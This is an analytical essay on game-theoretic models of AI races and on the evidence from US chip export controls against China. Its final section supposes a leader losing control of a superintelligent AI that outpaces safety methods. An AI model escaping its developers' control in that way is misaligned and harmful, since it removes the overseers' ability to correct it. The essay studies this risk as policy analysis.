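The model does not allow for wrong intelligence estimates of a rival, but its equations can show what an error could do. Suppose m = 6, e = 1, the leader's capability is 1.5, and its rival's is 0.2. If the leader wrongly believes that the rival is at 1.4 and expects an open race against it, the leader lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.37. It still wins almost every time, but the risk of disaster rises from 4% to 63%. Correcting an exaggerated estimate lowers the risk at every level of decisiveness in the table above, so it is one of the clearest policy implications of the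 model.

Underestimating a rival is harder to judge. Suppose the rival is at 1.2, but the leader thinks it is at 0.2 and chooses full safety, and the rival knows this. The risk of disaster is 31%, compared with 61% if the leader knew the truth, but the rival wins 70% of the time instead of 36%.

If the leader had felt secure, a public claim that a rival is catching up can therefore raise the risk of an accident, even if the claim is true. The claim changes little if the leader already expected a close race. A false claim has the same effect as the exaggerated estimate. An advocate who fears the rival's victory more than an accident may still want to make the claim.

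### Safety, intentions and compliance

Information about a rival's safety works differently from information about its capability. In the equations above, a state's best safety level rises with its rival's, because a careful rival is slower and its victory is less dangerous. Evidence that a rival tests its systems thoroughly should therefore make a state more careful, and evidence of recklessness should make it less careful. Inspectors who could confirm safety practices without revealing capabilities would avoid the danger of exposing a close race, although they might sometimes have to report recklessness.

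How much a rival fears disaster also affects the risk. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster, and assumed democracies mind it more than autocracies do. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. If a government assumes its rival does not care about catastrophe, good evidence that the rival does care should lower the risk.

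Models in which each side chooses only once leave out compliance, meaning whether a rival is actually holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Further progress by either can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the profit from advancing further. If they find out too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped first would lose ground while its rival carried on unaware. Hidden capabilities cause a similar problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

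Even this kind of transparency can backfire. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, firms race for ever in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race for ever. Faster detection can then destroy the equilibrium in which they stop early, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If detection becomes faster still, that equilibrium returns, because a firm that stops can count on a quick response. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even if a larger improvement would help.

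### Warnings that also reveal progress

Emery-Xu and colleagues take what each side knows as given, but developers often choose what to reveal. A single announcement can also carry several kinds of information. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure warned defenders and also showed competitors what Anthropic could build.

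Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a danger and can publish it or stay silent. A warning helps defenders reduce the danger, but a rival may take it as a sign that the laboratory is advanced and speed up to catch up. Advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

In Haotian Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories that find evidence of danger are advanced, and 18% of these publish it as a warning, compared with 28% of the others. A laboratory that publishes a warning therefore has exactly a 60% chance of being advanced. The rival speeds up only if it thinks this chance is at least 60%, so it is indifferent, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings. The warnings still lower the probability of an accident slightly. If an outside body raises the reward for publishing far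 enough, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings do more harm than good.

In the example, adding a confidential channel to defenders makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Some advanced laboratories use the channel, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of the remaining public warnings. This assumes that the rival cannot see the confidential reports, and the exact figures are only illustrative.

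Haotian Ding also shows that voluntary warnings always lower the risk if a laboratory's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would publish only if the protection outweighed the disadvantage of having rivals chase it. If publishing also brings fame, legal protection or a subsidy, a warning may not lower the risk, which matters for advocates who want to reward disclosure.

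The assumption that news of progress makes a rival speed up is plausible but does not always hold. Haotian Ding cites OpenAI's account that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But he notes that if a lead is too large to overcome, such news discourages the rival instead, as it does in other recent models of research races. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same division between close and distant rivals.

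In Haotian Ding's model, moderate rewards for warnings make the rival more likely to speed up after each warning. An official who introduced the rewards could easily miss this harm, because the warnings become more frequent, all of them are accurate, and the share from advanced laboratories stays the same. To notice it, the official would have to watch the rival's training runs as well as the warnings.

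## What the models predict when a rival is held back

Chip export controls affect a rival's capability directly, whereas disclosure only changes what each side knows about it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader's safety level is s = Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap and e is enmity. A control that widens the gap but also raises enmity can therefore make the leader more or less careful.

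### The break-even rule

The leader's safety level falls exactly when enmity grows by a larger percentage than the gap. For example, if the gap is 0.30 and enmity is 0.60, the safety level is 0.50. If a control then widens the gap to 0.40 and the rival's resentment raises enmity to 0.80, both have grown by a third and the safety level stays at 0.50. It would rise to 0.57 if enmity reached only 0.70, and fall to 0.44 if enmity reached 0.90. The rule and the example are new calculations from the formula, not results that Armstrong and colleagues published.

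The leader chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the laggard to overtake, so the laggard's enmity is what matters here. If the controls make the targeted country resentful, the leader becomes less careful, even if the leader's own attitude stays the same.

Under this rule, controls help most when the race is close and enmity is already high. Adding 0.10 to a gap of 0.05 triples it, while adding 0.10 to a gap of 0.50 widens it by only a fifth. Enmity can't exceed 1 in this model, so if it starts at 0.90 it can rise by at most 11%. Controls do worst when the leader is already fully careful. With a gap of 0.50 and enmity of 0.40, the leader chooses full safety, so a wider gap can't make it any safer. If a control then raises the gap to 0.60 and enmity to 0.70, the leader's safety level falls to 0.86.

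The break-even rule applies only to the leader. The laggard's safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, which falls from 0.20 to 0.10 in the first example, even though the leader's stays at 0.50. The laggard's lower safety level does no harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the laggard's AI never runs.

### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, lets either side use the technology. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the end of the period, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

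A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly, and if it fails harmlessly the race goes on. More powerful versions are more likely to win. Disaster is more likely when a state deploys at the limit of its knowledge than when it deploys one level below. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk. If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and a coin toss breaks ties. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each.

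A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows when it will gamble. Suppose it is at level 1, the leader is at level 2, and the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. Waiting then gives it −e. If it deploys now, it causes a disaster with probability r and fails harmlessly with probability h, after which it loses anyway. Deploying gives it −r − he, so it gambles when

e(1 − h) > r.

The left side is enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's current technology ends the race, by victory or disaster. Suppose the chance of disaster is 11%. The laggard then gambles once enmity passes 0.22 if a deployment has a 50% chance of ending the race, but only once enmity passes about 0.79 if that chance is 14%.

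Stafford and colleagues prove a similar rule for the full model, under some conditions on the risks and the speed of progress. The rule depends on enmity multiplied by the technology's chance of ending the race. When this product is very low, neither state deploys before reaching level 3, and there is no risk. When it is higher, the laggard still waits, but both states deploy if the laggard catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. When it is higher still, the laggard gambles on deploying while behind, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie, because a laggard that had caught up could deploy an equally powerful version that it understood better.

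The sizes of these effects can be very different. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, a deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11% chance of disaster, and a deployment one level below has a 1% chance. Progress is slow, with a 1% chance of moving up a level each period. If the weaker version of the technology has a 14% chance of ending the race, solving the model gives these overall risks of disaster:

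| Enmity | One state ahead | States tied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.6, the gap barely reduces the risk, and at 0.9 it makes the risk six times as high. A gap can help more when progress is fast. In another example, with an enmity of 0.3 and a 25% chance of progress each period, the risk can be 3.7% with a gap and 8.7% with a tie. The leader waits, and it has a good chance of mastering the technology before the laggard catches up.

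Stafford and colleagues study the least dangerous equilibrium, so a real race could turn out worse than these figures indicate. They find the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and when there are three racers. With three racers, the safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards when enmity is fairly low, and a three-way tie when enmity is high and the laggards' technology is effective.

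Evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weak. The laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had 338 participants. When both players had just chosen the safe option, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe one. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen the unsafe option, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. A rival's last move predicted a player's choice more reliably than position in the race did.

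In Stafford and colleagues' model, an export control that slows a hostile and capable laggard's progress keeps it in the position where it gambles. A control that makes the laggard's existing technology less effective may stop it from gambling. Chip controls could do both, because developers need chips to train new models and to run the ones they have.

Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about third countries. When a hostile laggard is ready to gamble, outsiders might make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against turning this into general advice, and think it may work better to reduce enmity or persuade both sides not to deploy. They also expect, though they did not model it, that corner-cutting would peak around the point where a laggard gives up. A control that gradually pushed a rival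 out of the race could therefore make the race more dangerous before the rival quit.

### Why the two models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the laggard's recklessness matters only because it threatens the leader's position, and a wider gap weakens that threat. In Stafford and colleagues' model, either side can cause a disaster, so the laggard's gamble is dangerous in itself. It can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may hurry to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

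Emery-Xu and colleagues study a case in between, an extension of their model in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. The loser's weight ranges from zero, as in the basic model, to one half. A larger weight makes the race more dangerous for two reasons. The loser is usually the weaker and less careful state, so counting it lowers the average. Each state also gains less from its own caution, because part of the benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins.

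When states know nobody's capability, the second effect scales down the safety each state chooses. If γ is the winner's weight and e is enmity, each state chooses γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e) times the safety it would choose if only the winner counted, unless the limit of full safety applies. With equal weights, each state chooses 55% as much safety when enmity is 0.9 and 85% as much when enmity is 0.3, since it then minds less if its rival benefits. The extension averages over all possible capability gaps, so it doesn't show whether widening a particular gap helps.

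In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm is past the safety threshold, so a laggard adds none. The leader can slow to the speed of safety research while the laggard catches up, and a bigger lead gives it longer to do so. This resembles Anthropic's argument that a lead leaves room for caution. But unless the danger is high, the leader slows down only if it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level. In one numerical example with moderate danger and a rival that always races, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it keeps racing, so it races. When the danger is high enough, the leader does better by slowing down briefly even against such a rival, because the risk avoided outweighs the lost ground.

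### How large an advantage has to be

Chip controls work by making computing power scarcer or more expensive for one side. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the price of computing power directly. Each developer buys some and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, it gets

performance p = B × X_p^β and safety = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ),

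where safety means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B are constants, α and β describe how well extra computing power improves safety and performance, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.

When the developers are identical, raising the price of computing power for all of them increases safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29%, because the higher performance adds more risk than the extra safety spending removes. More expensive computing power therefore makes the race safer. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 19%, so more expensive computing power makes the race more dangerous. It is hard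 to say which case applies to AI, because researchers have studied how safety improves with computing power much less than how performance does.

An export control raises the price of computing power for only one side. In a simulation that varied one developer's price, lowering it from a high level at first reduced safety, as long as θ was not too low. This implies that making computing power more expensive for a rival can raise safety.

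Jensen and colleagues mostly study subsidies, which lower one developer's costs. A large enough subsidy brings the risk of disaster close to zero, even if either developer could cause one, because the favoured developer can then stay ahead while being careful and its rival can't compete. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually lowers the risk, but it often raises the risk if the developer is only somewhat more serious about safety. Someone who defends controls because the leader is more cautious would therefore need to show that the difference in caution is large. These results may not fully apply to controls, though, because a subsidy also gives the leader more to spend on safety, while a control only takes resources from the rival.

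### When safer technology raises the risk

A leader could also try to reduce the danger by sharing safety research with the rival it is holding back. In Stafford and colleagues' model, this can backfire through what they call risk compensation: a state that had refrained from deploying the technology may start once the technology seems safe enough.

In their example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and deploying a version that a state understands well carries a 5% chance of disaster. They vary the chance of disaster from deploying the most powerful version a state can. As that chance falls below about 20%, and then below about 17%, both states become bolder. Solving the model on each side of these thresholds gives the overall risks in the last column.

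| Chance of disaster at full power | What the states do | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy at full power | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both deploy at full power from the start | 17% |

A safety advance that cuts the chance of disaster from 22% to 16% therefore more than quadruples the overall risk. Further improvements lower the overall risk, because both states are already deploying at full power. But even when the chance of disaster is 5%, the lowest value in the example, the overall risk is about 5%, still higher than when both states waited.

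When there is more enmity between states, they are willing to deploy more dangerous versions, so a given safety advance is less likely to tempt a state that was holding back. Risk compensation is therefore a bigger problem between fairly friendly rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until these reduce the risk substantially, or work on making weaker versions safer. This advice applies only if the states are holding back at first. If developers already release their most powerful systems, making those systems safer simply lowers the risk.

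### A pact that needs the right gap

A leader can also offer its rival something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models such a pact on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

In each period, two states decide whether to pay for research. Research can produce a discovery, which brings immediate benefits, but it can also cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which wins the race for the state that finds it. Under the pact, the laggard stops research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

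In one example, the pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather race because its chance of winning is so good. If the lead is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries because it is so likely to win. Under other assumptions, the pact holds for a wider range of leads.

Stafford and Trager find this pattern when the stakes of transformative AI are high and the benefits of ordinary discoveries are moderate. If those benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a pact, so a large gap prevents a race. If they are very large, at least one side won't cooperate, whatever the gap. Lower stakes can also prevent a pact. When the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share.

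Stafford and Trager treat not imposing export controls as a way to share technology. In their example, controls that widen the gap from one discovery to two make a pact possible, but controls that widen it to three remove the leader's reason to agree. A government that wants such a pact could therefore use controls to reach the right gap, then offer to relax them as the leader advances.

The pact doesn't always require good monitoring, because a laggard that could do research in secret may still prefer not to when transformative AI is far off or failures are costly. Sharing technology can also work where cash payments would not. If the leader pays the laggard to stop instead, the gap keeps growing, and the laggard can foresee that the payments will end once it is too far behind to race.

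Stafford and Trager's main historical evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but several countries that were close to being able to build them wanted something in return, so in 1967 and 1968 the superpowers added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager also cite studies suggesting that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. The bargain resembles the model's pact and shows that near rivals can demand technology in return for restraint. But the superpowers already had the bomb, so the treaty is weak evidence that the same bargain would work before anyone has won the race.

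### Predictions for export controls

The table gives the predictions of Armstrong and colleagues' model and Stafford and colleagues' model for a control that widens the gap and also makes the rival more hostile. A capable laggard is one that could still win with the technology it has, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model means the gap is small. The two models' predictions differ most for a laggard that is both capable and very hostile.

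| Enmity before the control | Laggard | If only the winner can cause a disaster | If either side can cause a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | Weak | Little to gain, because the leader may already choose full safety; extra enmity can lower it | Little to gain, because the laggard already waits |
| Moderate | Capable | Lower risk if the gap grows by a larger percentage than enmity, which is easier when the gap is small | Lower risk, sometimes only slightly, unless extra enmity makes the laggard gamble |
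| High | Weak | Probably lower risk, because enmity has little room to rise | Little change, as long as the laggard remains too weak to gamble |
| High | Capable | Lower risk, because a small gap can grow by a large percentage and enmity cannot | Higher risk, unless the control makes the laggard too weak to gamble |

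## Chip export controls since 2022: effects on the gap, on China's effort and on hostility

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. There are now four years of evidence on how far such controls widen the gap and how much hostility they cause, though the evidence on hostility is much weaker.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

The October 2022 rules covered every chip above certain performance limits. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designed weaker versions for Chinese buyers. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, tightened the rules and ended sales of those versions too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much weaker. The department restricted it in April 2025 but relented in July.

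In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing requirements for chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Six weeks later it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade deal with China, according to International Trade Insights (2025).

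The biggest loosening came in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese buyers. The formal rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), caps shipments of each such chip to China at half the quantity that goes to American customers. Regulators later approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to the Fortune commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

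Chinese companies also obtained chips illegally. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in as much computing power as 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal supply chains with another based on the number and size of sellers inside China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

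Other Chinese companies rented American chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal. The Fortune commentary cites research by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that puts rented chips at a quarter of the computing power available to China.

A scandal at Nvidia in November 2026 drew attention to these routes. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials believed to be a spy, PBS News reported in *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026). She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Huang resigned at the board's request, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after input from the US government. He told Congress on 1 December that he had not believed she was a spy and did not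 believe he had ever disclosed confidential information.

While Huang was out of the job, the Commerce Department filed a new rule on 16 November, which took effect on 19 November. According to the department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. On 23 November the department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia.

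### The gap in computing power and in models

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

Without controls the ratio would probably be smaller, but it is hard to say by how much. Nvidia held 90% of China's market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI estimates that China accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the company could still sell the first weakened chips there, and about 13% in the H20 period. If China had kept a 19% share and bought full-strength chips, it might have about twice the computing power it has now. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because American companies have greatly increased their spending since 2023 and China's share would likely have fallen anyway.

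The controls made legal computing power much more expensive, which also made smuggling very profitable. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s that together could do as many operations per second as 220,000 H100s, or about $80,000 for the equivalent of one H100. In the largest smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, servers worth $2.5 billion at the manufacturer's prices held the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s, or about $18,000 each. Smuggled chips can resell for twice the manufacturer's price, but even then they cost less than half as much per operation as the legal ones.

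If smuggled chips are a third of the computing power inside China, and rented chips abroad are a quarter of the total that Chinese companies use, the two routes supply about half of that total. Closing both would roughly double the American advantage. The research firm Rhodium Group similarly estimates in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold, although its scenario also ends H200 sales.

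The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For 2026, it estimates that models whose weights anyone can download lag by four months, which is a rough guide to the Chinese lag because the best of these models are Chinese. Stanford University's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (Caixin Global, April 2026).

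By late November the forecasts had changed. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to nine months. Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, described an American lead growing to nine months, up from three to six.

None of these studies measures how much of the lag the controls caused. Ahmed attributes the lag jointly to the controls, China's immature chip software, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic had already blamed distillation for the narrowing gap. If Chinese developers can copy much of what American models do, a lead in computing power gives a shorter lead in models.

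The most direct evidence comes from the companies. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said that growth in its cloud business would slow until 2028. An analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed chip curbs for both (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November can't have caused much of this by itself, so if the analyst is right, earlier shortages or fear of new ones caused most of it.

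So far, leaky controls seem to have kept China well behind in computing power but only a few months behind in models. Tighter controls may do more. The scandal partly determined when the controls were tightened, and that timing would normally help researchers separate the effect of tightening from ordinary fluctuations in the race. But American laboratories acted against distillation at about the same time, so even a clear slowdown in 2027 will have more than one explanation.

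### Did the controls speed up China's own effort?

Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that such controls push China to make its own chips. Rhodium Group estimates how much this matters by comparing forecasts of American computing power with forecasts of all the computing power available to Chinese companies, under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production.

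| American policy | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese growth | 2030, fast Chinese growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser: Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter: enforcement against smuggling and renting, no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly, the stricter policy leaves a wider gap. But if production would grow slowly without the stricter policy and grows quickly because of it, the gap in 2030 is 5 times under either policy, and the stricter policy gains only a few years of wider lead. This follows from Rhodium Group's figures, though Rhodium Group does not present them this way.

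Some evidence suggests that the controls changed what Chinese developers do. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied public code for language models to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around controls on computing power. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

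Comparing the two countries removes the effect of anything that hit both equally, such as a popular new model, but not the effect of causes specific to China. China had promoted open collaboration since 2015, and its five-year plans had made technological self-reliance a priority before the 2022 controls. Jin and colleagues describe their result only as an association, and copying code is very different from building a better model. DeepSeek, the best-known example of Chinese efficiency, trained its V3 and R1 models on a weakened chip that the first round of controls allowed, so both scarcity and this loophole may have contributed to its success.

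China's increased effort on chips has not yet produced much more output. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be about 1% if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. American controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips, so they give China a reason to build its own industry but deny it some of the equipment it needs. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, increased its monthly capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, according to Tao (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, but that figure covers all kinds of chips. Rhodium Group's fast-growth case is possible, but the evidence so far is closer to its slow-growth case.

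The loosening of controls in 2025 partly tested Huang's argument. If American restrictions were the main reason for China's push towards self-reliance, lifting them should have weakened that push. But when Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China itself restricted imports of the chip. This counts against the hope that selling chips will keep China dependent. A critic of the controls can reply that three years of restrictions had already taught Beijing never to rely on American supply.

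### Countermeasures and continued talks

China's limits on H20 imports fit what Rhodium Group describes as an attempt to become self-reliant by doing without American chips. At the same time, China's main intelligence service has made evading the American controls a national priority, according to the Fortune commentary. Chinese developers still release their models openly, and at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development and cooperation, as Jin and colleagues note.

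When the remote-access rule came out, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the rule and accused Washington of disrupting global supply chains. The Hindustan Times reported in *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) that American officials had been preparing for a response.

Yet controls on this scale did not end diplomacy. The two governments reached the trade deal of November 2025 only weeks after the United States extended its blacklist, and Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen days after the remote-access rule appeared.

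It is much harder to judge how the controls affected enmity, meaning how much Beijing would mind a safe American victory. Its public behavior is weak evidence, because a government may protest loudly to improve its bargaining position or keep talking while its fear grows. Other disputes would also have strained relations without chip controls, including Washington's 2019 blacklisting of Huawei and years of fights over tariffs. Jin and colleagues could use American developers as a comparison group, but there is no comparable case for estimating how hostile Beijing would have been without the controls.

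### The dispute among people worried about AI risk

People who fear an AI disaster disagree sharply about whether to support chip controls. Critics call the controls a declaration of hostility that is enough by itself to start an arms race. They also argue that separating the American and Chinese economies makes a race more attractive, because each side has less to lose from harming the other. Some consider earlier advocacy for the controls one of the AI safety movement's worst mistakes.

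The critics' best evidence is China's limits on H20 imports and its turn towards technology that Washington can't cut off. The spread of open models also matters for safety, since anyone who downloads a model can modify it, and no agreement between two governments would cover all of those users. Defenders of the controls can answer that Beijing wanted self-reliance before 2022, that its countermeasures have been fairly mild, and that talks continued. The claim that the controls alone started the race is therefore weak, though it is plausible that they made it somewhat more hostile.

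Defenders say that controls give the United States time and leverage. Anthropic wants limits on the speed of frontier development, and as Rhodium Group explains the argument, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. Defenders also point out that, unlike a subsidy, restricting chips does not directly speed up American laboratories. Their best evidence is the gap in computing power and the recent delays in China. They can also cite an estimate the Institute for Progress made when Washington was considering selling China the B30A, a chip more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. The institute estimated that Chinese laboratories could use the B30A to build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost.

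The critics have two good replies. One is that leads in AI don't last. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months while export controls were in force. Defenders blame smuggling, renting and distillation, and we should know within a year or two whether they are right. The other reply is that a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and none of the studies above measures whether American developers test more carefully when they are further ahead.

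There is little evidence on how much leverage export controls provide. Washington suspended one control, the blacklist extension, as part of a trade deal in November 2025, so controls can have some value in a negotiation. But a control already given up for economic concessions can't also be used to obtain an agreement on AI safety.

A disagreement about values underlies the argument about evidence, and no evidence about chips will settle it. Some defenders of the controls think that a safe AI controlled by the Chinese government would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, so even a moderate chance of it justifies some extra risk of an accident. Many critics think it would be far better than a catastrophe, since China's leaders presumably also want people to live good lives. In the models' terms, these defenders have higher enmity than the critics.

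### Where the record fits in the predictions

In the table of predictions for export controls, the case closest to the actual situation has moderate enmity, a capable laggard and a disaster that either side could cause. China is only months behind, and its companies release their models to the world, so an accident could come from either country. Continued trade and talks suggest that enmity was moderate, at least at first. The prediction for that case is that controls lower the risk, sometimes only slightly, unless extra enmity makes the laggard gamble on an unsafe deployment.

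This choice deserves little confidence because it depends on enmity, for which the evidence is weakest. If enmity was already high, the predicted risk from the same laggard is higher, unless the controls make it too weak to gamble. It is also possible that no current AI could win the race outright. China would then have little reason to gamble yet, and controls would make little difference to the risk for now.

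The case for controls is stronger under the simpler assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose the capability gap is measured by the lag in months, and the latest controls widen it from six months to nine. The gap then grows by half, so if enmity starts at 0.4, the leader becomes more careful as long as enmity stays below 0.6. If the lag instead grows from three months to nine, the gap triples, and even the maximum enmity of 1 could not cancel the benefit. These figures are only illustrative, because the nine-month lag is still a forecast and nobody knows how months of lag translate into the model's units.

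The effect on safety also depends on whether China loses computing power for training new models or for running existing ones. In Stafford and colleagues' model, weakening a hostile laggard's existing technology is safer than slowing its progress. Chinese analysts quoted in the Global Times expect the controls to hurt the training of new models most, and one said that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already run many existing ones. If they are right, the controls slow China's progress more than they limit its use of existing models, which the model implies is the more dangerous outcome if enmity is high.

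## When restraint is in a state's own interest

Several recent papers argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which a state would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. Whether restraint is stable then depends on what each side believes about the danger and about its rival. By contrast, people who support chip controls to hold China back usually assume that China would otherwise race as fast as it could. Critics of AI treaties tend to assume the same of every state, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

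### Why winning might not be worth it

*The Manhattan Trap* begins with two assumptions that supporters of racing often make: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, the race is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

One danger of racing is that it could lead to war, because a technology that could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent would give that rival a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. A rival that did not understand the stakes might not attack, but then it would not be racing either. The leading state is unlikely to be able to hide a project that needs so many chips and so much electricity. A rival might also choose not to attack if it still expected to win, but it would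 then have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

The leader could also lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of, and it would probably have improved too quickly for safety methods to keep up. If the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the system would be as powerful at home as abroad, so a country that raced to protect liberal democracy might stop being one.

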